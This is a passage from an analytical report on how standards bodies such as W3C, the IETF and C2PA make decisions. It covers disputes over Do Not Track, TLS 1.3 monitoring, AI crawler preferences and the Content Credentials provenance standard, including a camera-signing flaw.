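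In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default. This default would have protected many more people, but it gave advertisers a reason to ignore the signal, which no longer showed that a user had made a choice. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, left the talks in September 2013. W3C closed the working group in January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the system or planned to, and it published the text as a note instead of a standard.

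Incumbents were on both sides here too. Microsoft could use privacy to compete with Google, which made a browser but earned most of its money from advertising. Do Not Track failed without being voted down, because the companies that would have lost revenue could keep tracking users and W3C had no way to stop them.

Of the three W3C disputes, Do Not Track is the closest parallel to requiring platforms to display Content Credentials. In both cases, one group of companies can add information cheaply, but the public benefits only if another group acts on it at some cost. Do Not Track suggests that even an open process with cheap votes would not be enough to secure such a requirement. But it is only one case, and the disagreement over Microsoft's default may have made the outcome worse.

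### Decentralized Identifiers

A Decentralized Identifier, or DID, is an address that does not depend on a central registry. It can refer to a person, organisation or object. Each DID includes the name of a "method", which tells software how to look up the DID. One method might use a website and another a blockchain.

The working group finished its specification in 2021, and three members filed formal objections. Reed and Sabadello, in *Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, took notes at a meeting on the dispute led by one of the group's chairs. They name the objectors as Google, Apple and Mozilla, and reproduce the objections, one of them without its author's name:

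- Google argued that nobody could judge the standard without the methods it would rely on, none of which had got past "provisional" status. It wanted at least three methods to be ready first.
- The unnamed objector wanted at least one method that worked everywhere.
- Mozilla complained that the registry had more than 50 methods that did not work together, that some were centralised, and that those built on energy-hungry blockchains were bad for the climate. It wanted the specification to go back to being a draft.

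Microsoft, by contrast, supported publication, though it also wanted the group to define a common method later. It had implemented DIDs and planned to use them in its products.

The group replied that its charter had ruled out standardising methods, so the objectors were asking for work that W3C had told the group not to do. According to the notes, none of the three had raised issues while the group was writing the text, although Mozilla had expressed concerns about the charter. Some people at the meeting suspected that the companies wanted to delay a technology that threatened them. Others warned against guessing at motives and thought the criticism was reasonable.

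The Director overruled all three objections on 30 June 2022, according to W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022), and W3C (2022) announced the finished standard on 19 July. The three objectors, which between them make most of the world's browsers, could only delay the specification for several months, whereas three Steering Members are enough to stop one in C2PA.

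The publication of the DID standard is the best evidence from either body that a consortium can publish a standard against the wishes of very powerful members. It is weaker evidence that a consortium can impose burdens on them, because the standard does not require browsers to do anything. One participant at the 2021 meeting said that getting it adopted without the browser makers would be "not a huge victory". It is also unclear whether overruling the objectors served the public better, since their arguments about energy and compatibility were public-interest arguments too.

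### What C2PA and MLCommons could borrow

Like W3C, C2PA seeks consensus first and has royalty-free patent terms, and MLCommons opens many of its working groups to outsiders. The two newer bodies differ most from W3C in what they offer charities. The table uses undiscounted rates for an American non-profit.

| Body | Large company's annual fee for a full vote | Charity's annual fee | What the charity can vote on |
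|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode | $50,000 | $20,000 or $50,000 | Technical decisions, with half a vote or a full one |
| W3C | $77,000 | $7,900 | Elections and appeals, with the same vote as a company |
| C2PA | $35,000 for a Steering seat, by invitation | $5,000 | Working-group drafts only |
| MLCommons | $90,000 | $18,000 or $90,000; free with fewer than ten staff | Nothing, outside automotive benchmarks |

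The figures leave out Linux Foundation membership for C2PA and the joining fee for MLCommons.

Neither C2PA nor MLCommons has a procedure like W3C's formal objection, which can challenge the substance of a decision as well as the way it was made. Had W3C's rules applied when C2PA stopped accepting certificates that small publishers had made themselves, a community newspaper could have objected without being a member. If the staff could not settle the matter, someone would have had to explain in writing why the risk of forgery outweighed the newspaper's access. Judging by the Council's record, the newspaper would probably still have lost, but the public would have known who made the decision and why.

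C2PA could adopt this without changing anyone's vote, so its members might accept it more readily than new seats on the Steering Committee. C2PA would need people independent of the companies concerned to judge the objections. W3C can use elected bodies and its own staff for this, but C2PA's chairs work for Steering Members.

Unicode's stability policies suggest another safeguard. C2PA could require a unanimous vote, instead of the usual 75%, to remove a few named protections, such as the rule that nobody has to reveal their identity. But this would also make it harder to fix a flawed rule. A misspelt character name in Unicode harms nobody, whereas a permanent promise to accept self-made certificates would have prevented C2PA from responding if forgers began to use them.

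## IETF: decisions without members or votes

The IETF has neither members nor votes. Anyone can join a working group by subscribing to its mailing list. People take part as individuals, whoever employs them. The IETF publishes their messages, the drafts and the meeting minutes. Its record helps show how much influence large companies would keep if a consortium abolished fees and votes.

### How a working group decides

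*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, explains the principles behind the IETF's decisions. The IETF approved the document, but it is not binding. A working group needs "rough consensus", and its chair judges whether the group has reached it. The chair asks who cannot live with a proposal and why. The group can then change the draft to meet a technical objection or explain why the problem is not worth fixing. Once it has done either, the chair may declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy. The chair may not declare it if the group has ignored the objection, however few people raised it.

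Suppose a group is designing a record for photographs. Forty people support a rule that software must reject any record in which the time of capture is later than the time of signing. One engineer objects that cheap cameras often have the wrong time, so the rule would reject genuine photographs. In a vote, the rule would pass 40 to 1. Under rough consensus, the chair cannot go ahead until someone answers the objection, and forty messages of support do not count as an answer. If someone tests a range of cameras and finds the problem is very rare, and the group decides the rule is still worth having, the chair can go ahead. If the engineer had merely preferred a different date format, the chair could have gone ahead at once.

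This approach should also make it useless to pack a meeting. Resnick imagines an objector who recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information, gets no reply and proceeds without them. Under this approach, the 230 people whom the steel companies recruited in 1980 would not have affected the decision, since none of them spoke. A company that sent ten engineers with plausible arguments would be much harder to dismiss.

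At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an idea. The hum is supposed to show where discussion should start, and final decisions should be made on the mailing list. Resnick also rejects deals in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals, because that leaves both problems in the text. But Resnick wrote the document partly because IETF practice was coming to resemble voting. Simcoe's finding that commercial participation slowed IETF standards suggests that companies fight hard over them even without votes.

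Someone who thinks a chair misjudged consensus can appeal to the chair, then to the area director who oversees the group, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves finished standards, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. Complaints that the rules themselves are unfair go to the trustees of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF. A technical error is always a valid ground for appeal, whereas C2PA's members can appeal only against procedural errors.

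### The banks and TLS 1.3

TLS encrypts traffic to web addresses beginning with "https". In older versions, a server could use one long-term private key to set up all its connections. A bank could copy that key to its monitoring equipment, record the traffic inside its own network and decrypt it when necessary. A thief or a government with the key could also decrypt traffic, even if it had been recorded years earlier. For version 1.3, the working group replaced this method with a form of Diffie-Hellman key exchange that uses new secrets for each connection.

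In a toy example, the client and the server agree publicly on the numbers 5 and 23. The client picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. The client then computes 19⁶ and the server 8¹⁵, and both get a remainder of 2, their shared key. With realistically large numbers, an eavesdropper who saw only the 8 and the 19 could not work out the key, but anyone who also knew the server's 15 could do so easily. If the server always uses 15, anyone who gets that number can decrypt every connection, but if it picks a new number each time and deletes the old one, nobody can go back and decrypt earlier traffic.

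In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a financial industry group, asked the working group to delay its last call for comments until it found a way to preserve monitoring. Kennedy (2016) explained that firms were legally required to keep certain records of employees' communications, and that they remained liable even after firing an employee who evaded the controls. BITS also argued that the main alternative, equipment that intercepts and re-encrypts each connection, added delay and risk at every point where a bank needed to monitor traffic.

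The first replies were unsympathetic. Ladd (2016) invited BITS to propose a solution but added, "don't pretend your problems are our problems." When someone suggested involving the firms' network staff, Rich Salz answered in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016) that nothing had ever stopped them from taking part, which was "as simple as joining a mailing list." Kennedy replied that companies also used IETF protocols on private networks, so the group should consider their needs too.

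The supporters returned with a proposal in July 2017. *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms et al., 2017) described an optional configuration in which a server would keep reusing one Diffie-Hellman secret, so that monitoring equipment could hold a copy. Critics called it wiretapping. After a discussion in Prague that month, the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on the problem. Russ Housley (2017), who co-wrote the proposal, reported that the room was evenly split.

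The second version, Housley and Droms's *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (March 2018), added a requirement that the client opt in before the server could share the key. Stephen Farrell, in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018), objected to giving the topic any more meeting time, arguing that the Prague meeting had shown a clear lack of consensus. One of the chairs replied that there had been no consensus to stop discussing it either, and kept it on the agenda.

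At the London meeting on 19 March, according to the minutes (IETF, 2018), supporters said that companies needed to decrypt traffic to trace faults, detect fraud and monitor the performance of complicated applications. A submission to the IETF called such monitoring "mission critical". Supporters also thought that the opt-in dealt with the privacy problem on the open internet.

Opponents answered that a client could agree to share a key without knowing who would receive it, and that a state could force operators to hand keys over. They also pointed out that TLS 1.3 had gone through formal security analysis and this extension had not. One participant asked why the feature had to be part of the protocol, since machines inside a data centre could share keys separately. Another suggested restricting it to traffic between servers, but a speaker replied that some companies needed it for other clients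 too. The final hum showed "no consensus to adopt", and the IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without the option. According to Gillmor, the first proposal failed largely because it changed TLS's security model and there was too little analysis of those changes.

The supporters then turned to ETSI, a European standards body. On the day of the London meeting, Tony Rutkowski concluded in *The IETF participant choice* (2018) that the IETF would not take on the work. A later message in the same exchange said that ETSI's cybersecurity committee was "moving ahead" with its own solutions. Later in 2018, ETSI published a variant of TLS in which servers reuse a Diffie-Hellman secret. It first called the variant Enterprise TLS, then dropped "TLS" from the name after the IETF objected. An ordinary TLS 1.3 client can connect to a server that works this way, so the IETF's decision did not prevent the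 practice. This closely resembles the forum shopping that Lerner and Tirole modelled, except that the supporters chose a friendlier body only after a tougher one had refused them.

The dispute is good evidence that a standards body can refuse a well-funded industry and keep a protection for the public. The refusal forced banks to redesign their monitoring or depart from the standard. But the banks were mostly users of TLS. Browser makers would have had to add the opt-in, and they had little reason to want it. The refusal therefore imposed no unwanted duty on the IETF's most powerful implementers, whereas C2PA would impose one on its own if it required platforms to display Content Credentials.

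The protection was also already in the draft, so the people who wanted to weaken it needed consensus, which they could not get because the room was evenly split. C2PA's 75% rule favours the existing text in the same way.

### What participation costs

Employers pay for most participants' time at the IETF, and many of the people who write its documents work for large companies, including network equipment makers such as Cisco and Huawei. The principle that people speak for themselves still has some effect. Droms, for example, worked for a consultancy when the first TLS proposal appeared and for Google by the time of the second, but the second did not commit Google to anything.

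Travel matters more than the formal rules suggest. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the working group on AI preferences scheduled meetings in Madrid, Zürich, Montreal, Toronto and Vienna. People can follow meetings remotely, as Rutkowski did in 2018, and object by email for free. However, according to minutes from IETF (2026), one of the group's chairs said that it made progress at its special meetings and little between them. Someone who relies on the mailing list may therefore find that people at the last meeting have already settled most of the wording.

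Expertise is another barrier, as it is in ISO's committees. A chair can more easily judge whether a group has answered an engineering objection, such as "This algorithm will overload the network", than one like "This signal will not save my newspaper", which may be just as important.

### Publishers, AI developers and a signal for crawlers

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to let publishers state how AI developers may use their content. The group is writing two documents, one defining a vocabulary of preferences and the other a way to attach them to content. Publishers could attach them through robots.txt, for example, a website's file of instructions for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, both documents were due in August 2025, and the IETF later moved the date to August 2026.

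In September 2025, the chairs thought the drafts were nearly ready and asked for final comments. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), several participants objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so a preference about "AI" was like a preference about which programming language someone may use. Search engines, for example, use AI throughout their systems, even when they only display links. The group accepted the point and started to rewrite its categories around purposes. A voting body might have published the first version on time, with a flaw that many publishers would have discovered later.

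A year later, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, still had to warn that their draft did not reflect the group's consensus. It has three categories:

- **AI training:** using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- **AI use:** feeding content into a generative model, unless the user supplied it directly.
- **Search:** selecting content and directing users to it, with links and excerpts but no generated summaries.

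A newspaper could write "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse training but stay in search results. Its preference on AI use would then count as "unknown", and the draft does not specify how a developer should treat an unknown preference. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. But developers may decide whether to follow any of these preferences, unless a law or contract requires them to.

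Publishers care a great deal about AI use because readers may have no reason to visit a site if a chatbot answers from its articles. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* mentions data on lost visits to small publishers and complaints about garbled "Frankenstein recipes". One participant replied that controlling how people use information after publication conflicted with the basic bargain of the open web. Open Future (2026) had called two earlier positions on a similar category "irreconcilable". EDRLab, which works on digital publishing, asked why the group spent so much time on search when AI input was more important.

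Others besides AI companies have doubts. Writing for EFF, Noble (2026) argued in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is a central benefit of the internet. Libraries and researchers also crawl the web, and in April participants discussed how to reassure them that the preferences would not override legal exceptions for public-interest work.

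A show of support settles little at the IETF, as the definition of training illustrates. In an April poll, participants in the room strongly preferred a broad definition covering AI models in general, but by September the draft covered only generative models. There was a technical case for the change, since participants had warned earlier that a broad definition might catch harmless tools such as spam filters. Outsiders can look for the reasons in the public archive, which they cannot do with C2PA, but they would have to read a lot to establish whether the change was due to the best argument or the most persistent participants.

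On 30 October 2026, while the group was still arguing about AI use, four of the largest AI companies announced their own signal. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley) proposes that websites add a few lines to robots.txt to refuse AI training by all crawlers at once. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Kelley works at Anthropic and that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have committed to support the signal by 2027. Kelley's document is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which has no formal standing, but Cooper expects it could become the de facto standard.

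The signal should help publishers, many of whom now keep a growing list of crawlers to block one by one. Existing crawlers can also read the new lines more easily than the working group's own format. But the companies chose the signal's scope. They borrowed the group's definition of training, which the group had nearly agreed on, and left out search and AI use. Cooper points out that two of the four companies hold almost the whole web search market and could have offered a search preference in the same way.

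Companies will apply the signal somewhat differently. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which its Gemini model draws on web pages to support an answer. This partly meets what publishers want on AI use. At Microsoft, sites that rely on two older tags to opt out will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and commits the company to keep honouring its existing crawler controls.

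Apple did something similar when it shortened the life of website certificates without waiting for a vote. Its change burdened other companies, whereas these four accepted a limit on themselves and chose how far it would go. If most websites adopt their signal, the four will have less reason to agree to the wider vocabulary, and publishers cannot outvote them or make them follow that vocabulary.

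### The six bodies compared

The prices are annual fees in US dollars and leave out joining fees and Linux Foundation membership.

| Body | Who decides on the text | Price of a vote | Final approval | Appeals | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | Working groups, by consensus or a 75% vote | $5,000 in working groups; $35,000 and an invitation for the Steering Committee | Steering Committee of 11 | On procedure only | Specifications and member list; no minutes or vote counts |
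| MLCommons | Working groups, many open to outsiders | $18,000 or $90,000 for companies; free for academics; no full vote for charities | Unclear | Unclear | Election results, benchmark methods and some grades |
| Partnership on AI | Staff and participating partners | No vote on texts for sale | Board approves strategy, not the substance of projects | Unclear | Partner list; contributors rarely named |
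| Unicode | Technical committee, by consensus or a simple majority | $50,000, or $20,000 for half a vote | Technical committee, in step with ISO | A two-to-one vote can overturn a precedent | Minutes, many proposals and vote totals |
| W3C | Working groups, by consensus | $953 to $77,000, depending on size, type and country | W3C, after members review the text | Formal objections from anyone; members can force a vote | Drafts, most discussions and rulings on objections |
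| IETF | Individuals, with a chair judging rough consensus | No votes | Internet Engineering Steering Group | On technical or procedural grounds, in several steps | Drafts, mailing lists and minutes |

C2PA most resembles Unicode. In both, a small group of large companies pays for the votes that matter most and makes the products that bring the standard to the public. C2PA took its patent terms from W3C but, unlike W3C, has a committee of invited companies that must approve every specification. C2PA is also more closed than Unicode, and its decisions are easier to block.

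MLCommons is closer to W3C. Its fees rise with the size of the member organisation, its members elect leaders, and outsiders can join many of its technical groups. The main difference is that charities can vote as equals only in W3C.

Of the three older bodies, the IETF is the most like the Partnership on AI, though the match is not close. In both, companies cannot buy a vote on a text and are free to ignore the result. But anyone can look up who argued for an IETF standard and how the group answered objections, which is seldom possible with the Partnership's papers.

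## What the C2PA standard requires and who may sign

C2PA keeps its votes private but publishes the specification its members approved. The strictest requirements in version 2.3 of the Content Credentials specification, dated January 2026, apply to the tools that write records. Most of the measures that would cost platforms money are optional.

### Duties and options

The table summarises C2PA's main rules. The last column gives C2PA's reason for each rule where it has published one. For the other rules, outsiders can only infer the motive.

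| Feature | Rule in version 2.3 | Who would pay for a stricter rule | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | Every standard manifest needs a signature and exactly one hard binding | Toolmakers, who already bear this cost | Stated: validators need both to check who signed and whether the file has changed |
| Marking of AI generation | A generator that writes a record must mark the picture as AI-made; naming the model is optional | Makers of AI generators | Inferred |
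| Complete list of edits | Tools should state whether their list is complete | Makers of editing software | Inferred |
| Redaction | Later tools may remove details but must leave a trace; they may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding | Makers of editing software, if they had to offer it | Stated: the protected entries are essential to the file's history and integrity |
| Watermark or fingerprint | Optional | Makers of cameras and generators, and whoever stores copies of the records | Inferred |
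| Keeping earlier records | Editing tools should carry them over | Makers of editing software, and platforms if the rule covered them | Inferred |
| Display | Software that shows data from an invalid record must add a warning; the display rules do not oblige it to show valid ones | Platforms | Partly stated: C2PA designed the standard for opt-in adoption |
| Online check for revoked certificates | Optional | Makers of validators, and viewers, who would lose some privacy | Stated: privacy |
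| Trusted time-stamp | Tools should add one if possible | Toolmakers | Partly stated: some tools cannot reach a trusted source of time |

These rules bind only those who choose to follow the standard, so an AI generator need not write records at all. If it does, no later tool may delete the entry that marks the picture as AI-made while keeping the rest of the record. A stricter rule might require the name of the model, or a watermark that survives when the record is lost. Six of the eleven Steering Members make generators and would have to comply. Watermarks would also require someone to keep a copy of each record and let viewers' software search for it.

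Redaction is meant to protect people whose details end up in a record. Suppose a protester sends a newspaper a photograph from a C2PA camera, and the record contains the location and a small preview of the picture. If the newspaper blurs a bystander's face, the preview still shows it. Editing software can delete the preview and the location from the earlier record and then sign a new one. The new record must list the deleted entries by type, so readers can see that a preview is missing but not what it showed. Redaction removes a whole entry, so deleting the location may also delete the camera's make, which could have helped readers judge the picture. The World Privacy Forum cites C2PA's warning that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

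C2PA is less strict about keeping records than about protecting them from tampering. One of its design goals is to maintain provenance "across multiple tools, from creation through all subsequent modification" to publication. But an editing program "should" copy a picture's existing record into the new file and is not required to, so it can follow every binding rule and still lose the picture's history. A platform that resizes pictures without reading or writing records is neither a generator nor a validator in C2PA's terms, so the rules do not apply to it.

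A record without a trusted time-stamp stops validating when the signer's certificate expires, so a photograph of a war crime might lose its proof of origin long before a trial. Making time-stamps compulsory would prevent this, but toolmakers would have to pay for a time-stamping service and cameras would need a connection to it.

C2PA explains its revocation rules in the most detail. A validator that asks an issuer whether a certificate is still valid can reveal to an observer which picture someone is checking, so C2PA makes the query optional. It forbids published lists of revoked certificates because software would have to download a whole list for each issuer, which can take a long time. This reason does not address the argument by Golaszewski and colleagues that such lists would be better for privacy.

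C2PA's history of changes since version 1.0 lists several new duties for tools but no new duty to show records to the public. Since version 2.1, for example, every standard manifest has had to state whether the tool created or opened the file, and editing software has had to check the records of any material it brings in. Critics could see this pattern as capture, but a voluntary standard written by charities might look much the same, because a duty to display records would bind only the platforms that volunteered for it. There is also no public record of platforms defeating a proposal for such a duty.

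### Who made the picture

In January 2024, C2PA removed personal identity from the core specification with version 2.0. It also removed a type of credential that could identify people and introduced a trust list for hardware and software. The signature now attests to what a product did, such as taking a photograph or cropping it.

According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core specification omits attribution to remain "maximally privacy-preserving". Scott Perry, who helped design C2PA's conformance programme, gave a more practical reason in a talk in May 2025. Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a machine-written summary that Perry checked, reports that C2PA wanted to build a platform and let others deal with all the different claims people might make about themselves.

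The Creator Assertions Working Group took over this work. Under its specification, a photographer who wants credit adds an identity assertion to the record and signs it with a separate credential. According to Creator Assertions, the assertion proves that the photographer controls a digital identity and describes the photographer's role. A viewer's software can check the assertion independently of the camera's signature. If the photographer instead types a name into an editing program, C2PA treats the name as "gathered" information. The program's signature then protects the name from tampering, but the signer does not vouch for its accuracy.

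This division probably helps anonymous photographers most and hurts newsrooms most. To show viewers its own name as well as its editing software's, a broadcaster needs a second credential, and its viewers need software that supports the extension. Toolmakers benefit because they do not have to verify their customers' identities, but it is only an inference that this influenced the decision.

The privacy risk remains despite this division. World Privacy Forum describes how developers can connect C2PA records to commercial and government identity systems, and warns that products may override C2PA's privacy guidance. Because the records are machine-readable, any system that supports the standard can collect and analyse them. In WITNESS's hypothetical case from 2026, editing software adds a user's account details by default, so a person could lose anonymity without choosing to. C2PA's checks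 on products might miss this, since Perry described gathered information as outside C2PA's responsibility.

C2PA has also softened its language on creators' control. In an earlier edition of the specification, C2PA wrote that creators "always have control" over whether a record includes provenance data. In version 2.3, it only "strongly" encourages toolmakers to let creators control whether certain data is included. C2PA may simply have corrected an overstatement, since the earlier sentence was not phrased as a duty. But toolmakers could have met a binding rule by adding little more than a settings menu, so expense is a weak explanation for leaving it out.

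### Permission to train AI

Version 2.0 also removed the "Training & Data Mining" assertion, which let creators permit or refuse the use of their work to train AI. In March 2024, Rosenthol, the Adobe scientist who chairs C2PA's Technical Working Group, told a W3C discussion group that "we have moved the TDM [text and data mining] assertion to a new group", which was again the Creator Assertions Working Group. Another participant noted that the new group's draft closely resembled the old assertion but could no longer carry C2PA's label.

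C2PA's 1.x specification included an assertion on data mining, which C2PA later removed. Two years later, an EU consultation still referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions". C2PA (2026) responded on 22 January that its specification contained no standard assertion on data mining or digital rights management, that both were out of scope, and that third parties could add their own extensions.

A refusal of AI training stored in a picture's C2PA record can stay with the picture when someone copies it to another site. This is an advantage over a refusal in a robots.txt file, because the photographer doesn't control the other site's instructions to crawlers. But the refusal is lost if the record is lost, and nothing in the record can force an AI developer to obey it. A stricter rule would require developers to read every picture's record before training on it and to exclude pictures whose creators had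 refused.

AI developers had an obvious reason to want the assertion removed, but the timing only partly fits that explanation. Adobe and Microsoft were on the Steering Committee in January 2024, but Google joined the following month, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon later that year. Google may have shared its views before joining, though no public evidence shows this.

C2PA's history of changes gives another explanation, listing the removal among the results of the "philosophical change" that made hardware and software the signers. This makes some sense, because permission to train on a photograph comes from the rights holder, not the camera. Adobe also helped preserve the idea, since its employee Eric Scouten led the group that took over the assertion.

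Public-interest groups also disagree with one another here. Photographers who want to refuse AI training no longer have a place to do so in the core standard, which more software is likely to support than an extension. But WITNESS opposes using C2PA for copyright management because it endangers creators' anonymity. If people had to attach provenance records to refuse training, refusing would be hardest for the people most at risk from such a record.

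### From application to trusted signature

Anyone can write software that produces Content Credentials. Getting other people's software to trust them is harder. C2PA opened its conformance programme in June 2025, and the route for a new product, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* and C2PA's FAQs describe it, is roughly as follows:

1. The maker fills in an expression of interest. It does not have to be a member of C2PA.
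2. It documents the product's security. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate issuer SSL.com, lists the main topics as how the product generates its signing keys, where it stores them and how it prevents unauthorised signing.
3. The programme's staff review the evidence and ask questions. The maker also signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
4. If C2PA accepts the product, it adds it to a public list of conforming products.
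5. The maker applies for a certificate from an issuer on the trust list. The issuer may ask for more evidence, such as proof from the device's hardware.
6. The product signs its records with the certificate. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, every conforming validator has to consult C2PA's list when it checks a signature.

The programme currently has two assurance levels. Level 2 demands stricter controls than Level 1, including hardware protection. C2PA sets the highest level a product can reach, and the certificate records the level of each copy or device, which may be lower. A viewer's software could therefore treat a phone with a secure chip differently from a simple web application. In the talk, Perry mentioned plans for four levels in total.

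Certificate issuers also go through the programme and must follow C2PA's certificate policy. C2PA decides who may sell trusted certificates, but the issuers set their own prices. According to Trust over IP, C2PA also planned to introduce a fee structure for the programme itself.

The Steering Committee governs the programme, and its Conformance Task Force administers it. The companies on the committee therefore set the terms on which their competitors' products, and their own, become trusted. Perry said the legal agreements include mediation and other ways to resolve disputes. This gives a rejected company more recourse than the membership agreement gives an ordinary member who objects to a specification, but it is not the independent oversight that WITNESS asked for.

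An issuer can revoke one product's certificates, while C2PA can set a date after which validators stop accepting any of an issuer's signatures. Records signed before that date remain valid if they have a trusted time-stamp. Without one, the validator uses the current date and rejects them. Dropping a careless issuer could therefore also hurt careful toolmakers who bought its certificates but did not pay for time-stamps.

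When the programme launched, applicants mostly vouched for themselves, although C2PA describes it as "risk-based, transparent and unbiased" and promises "stringent" requirements in its FAQs. Perry said that C2PA had no way yet to make sure companies met the specification, and that independent checks would come later. Staff could spot gaps in an applicant's documents, but a company that described its product inaccurately might well have passed.

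The programme also ended the use of an interim list that had determined which signers C2PA's own verification website accepted. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. Products on it can keep signing until their certificates expire, but validators no longer have to accept their signatures. C2PA made the change gradual to avoid disrupting existing products, which gave both small and large toolmakers some time to apply.

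### The camera that signed a flying pug

The system faced a difficult test within days with Nikon's Z6III camera. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let the camera sign photographs, saying it wanted to protect people and companies from the effects of falsified images. Owners had to request a certificate through Nikon's online service and load it onto the camera.

In early September, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make Nikon's Z6III camera sign pictures it had not taken. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA support onto the Z6III's memory card, then used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a neutral image, such as a black frame. The Z6III signed the result as its own photograph.

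Horshack later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, not a photograph of a screen. Horshack faked the credentials with an ordinary camera function while the cryptography worked as intended, although C2PA's FAQs state that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards.

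Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from getting certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's service, so Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World reports in *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

The available validation tools continued to accept Horshack's fakes after the revocation because they did not check for revoked certificates by default. When users switched the check on, the fakes failed validation. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check automatic, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

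Nikon deserves credit for its response. It withdrew a new feature within weeks and told customers that their signed pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. This also hurt honest photographers, because revocation affects their pictures as well as fakes. But Nikon could not make other companies' software detect the revocation, and C2PA's rules did not require that software to check online. There was a genuine privacy reason for not requiring the check, but as a result a known fake still looked authentic.

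Other designs would have helped only partly. C2PA recommends that a tool fetch proof of its certificate's status before signing and attach it to the record, which avoids the privacy problem. But for fakes signed before Nikon revoked the certificates, that proof would have shown that the certificates were still valid. Website certificates have a similar weakness, and the browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum responded by shortening the certificates' lifetimes. Shorter lifetimes for camera certificates would limit the damage from a flaw, but photographers would have to renew them more often, possibly from places with no internet connection.

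It is unclear whether Nikon had applied to the conformance programme, which had opened only three months earlier. A review of documents about signing keys might have missed this flaw anyway, because nobody stole or misused a key. To find it, someone would have had to try the camera's functions one by one. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues advised people not to rely on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The Nikon case is only one failure, but it supports their advice, because a court or newsroom using a standard validator could have accepted the pug image.

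### What outsiders have to do

The specification is free to license, and the project offers open-source software for reading and writing records. DigiCert (2026), a certificate issuer, says it is a misconception that developers need only this software, and compares the conformance programme to product certification. A small company without a certificate from a listed issuer can still produce records that are "valid" in C2PA's terms, meaning that the signature checks out and nobody has altered the record, but they will not be "trusted".

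The price of a certificate can be a serious obstacle for a two-person company. SSL.com argues in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that enterprise pricing would produce "a standard that only enterprises can fully participate in". It therefore gives makers of approved products a free Level 1 certificate, valid for one year. The offer brings SSL.com potential customers, but it also removes one of the most obvious costs.

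The free certificate has limits. According to *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, another SSL.com page, the maker also gets 2,500 free time-stamps a year, although the company's announcement put the number at 10,000. A camera app that time-stamps every photograph and has 100 users who each take one a week would need 5,200 time-stamps a year, about twice the lower allowance. An app that signs on each user's phone may also need device certificates, which SSL.com offers only in its enterprise tier. The free certificate is available only after C2PA has approved the product, so the maker still has to spend time on the security documents and the legal agreement.

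Open-source projects have a further problem because their code is public but a signing key has to stay secret. If volunteers put the key in the program, anyone could extract it and sign fakes. The volunteers would probably have to run a signing server instead and find an organisation willing to enter the agreement with C2PA. Open-source licences allow others to change the program, but anyone who did so would not get the key and would presumably need separate approval.

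An anonymous source can use an approved camera or app without applying for anything, and the core record will identify the product, not the person. But the maker may know more than the record contains. Nikon's customers had to register for the signing service, so the company could presumably have linked certificates to accounts. A source whose phone does not support the standard has no trusted record, and World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA metadata can itself make content seem less trustworthy.

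C2PA has decent reasons for these barriers. Perry explained that it had published a specification but could not control how companies used it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification, which assures buyers that devices from different makers will work together. The comparison leaves out a difference in who is harmed by exclusion. A community newspaper whose video of a corrupt mayor is untrusted cannot film the event again, whereas someone with an uncertified headset can buy another one.

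The Nikon case strengthens C2PA's argument, because if an experienced camera maker can sign fakes by accident, an unreviewed tool could too. It also suggests that the barriers are in the wrong place. The programme asks small developers for documents and agreements, but the missing protection was a check in the software that reads the records.

The specification allows validators to trust signers who are not on C2PA's own list. A validator may let its user keep a private "address book" of signers so that, for example, an editor can accept pictures from a known freelancer. The validator's maker must not fill in this address book in advance, so it helps only people who already know the signer. C2PA also recommends that validators let users add other trust lists, including those maintained by outside organisations. A press association could run one for small newsrooms, but each platform would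 decide whether its users could turn it on.

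## Whether members apply the standard, and what law adds

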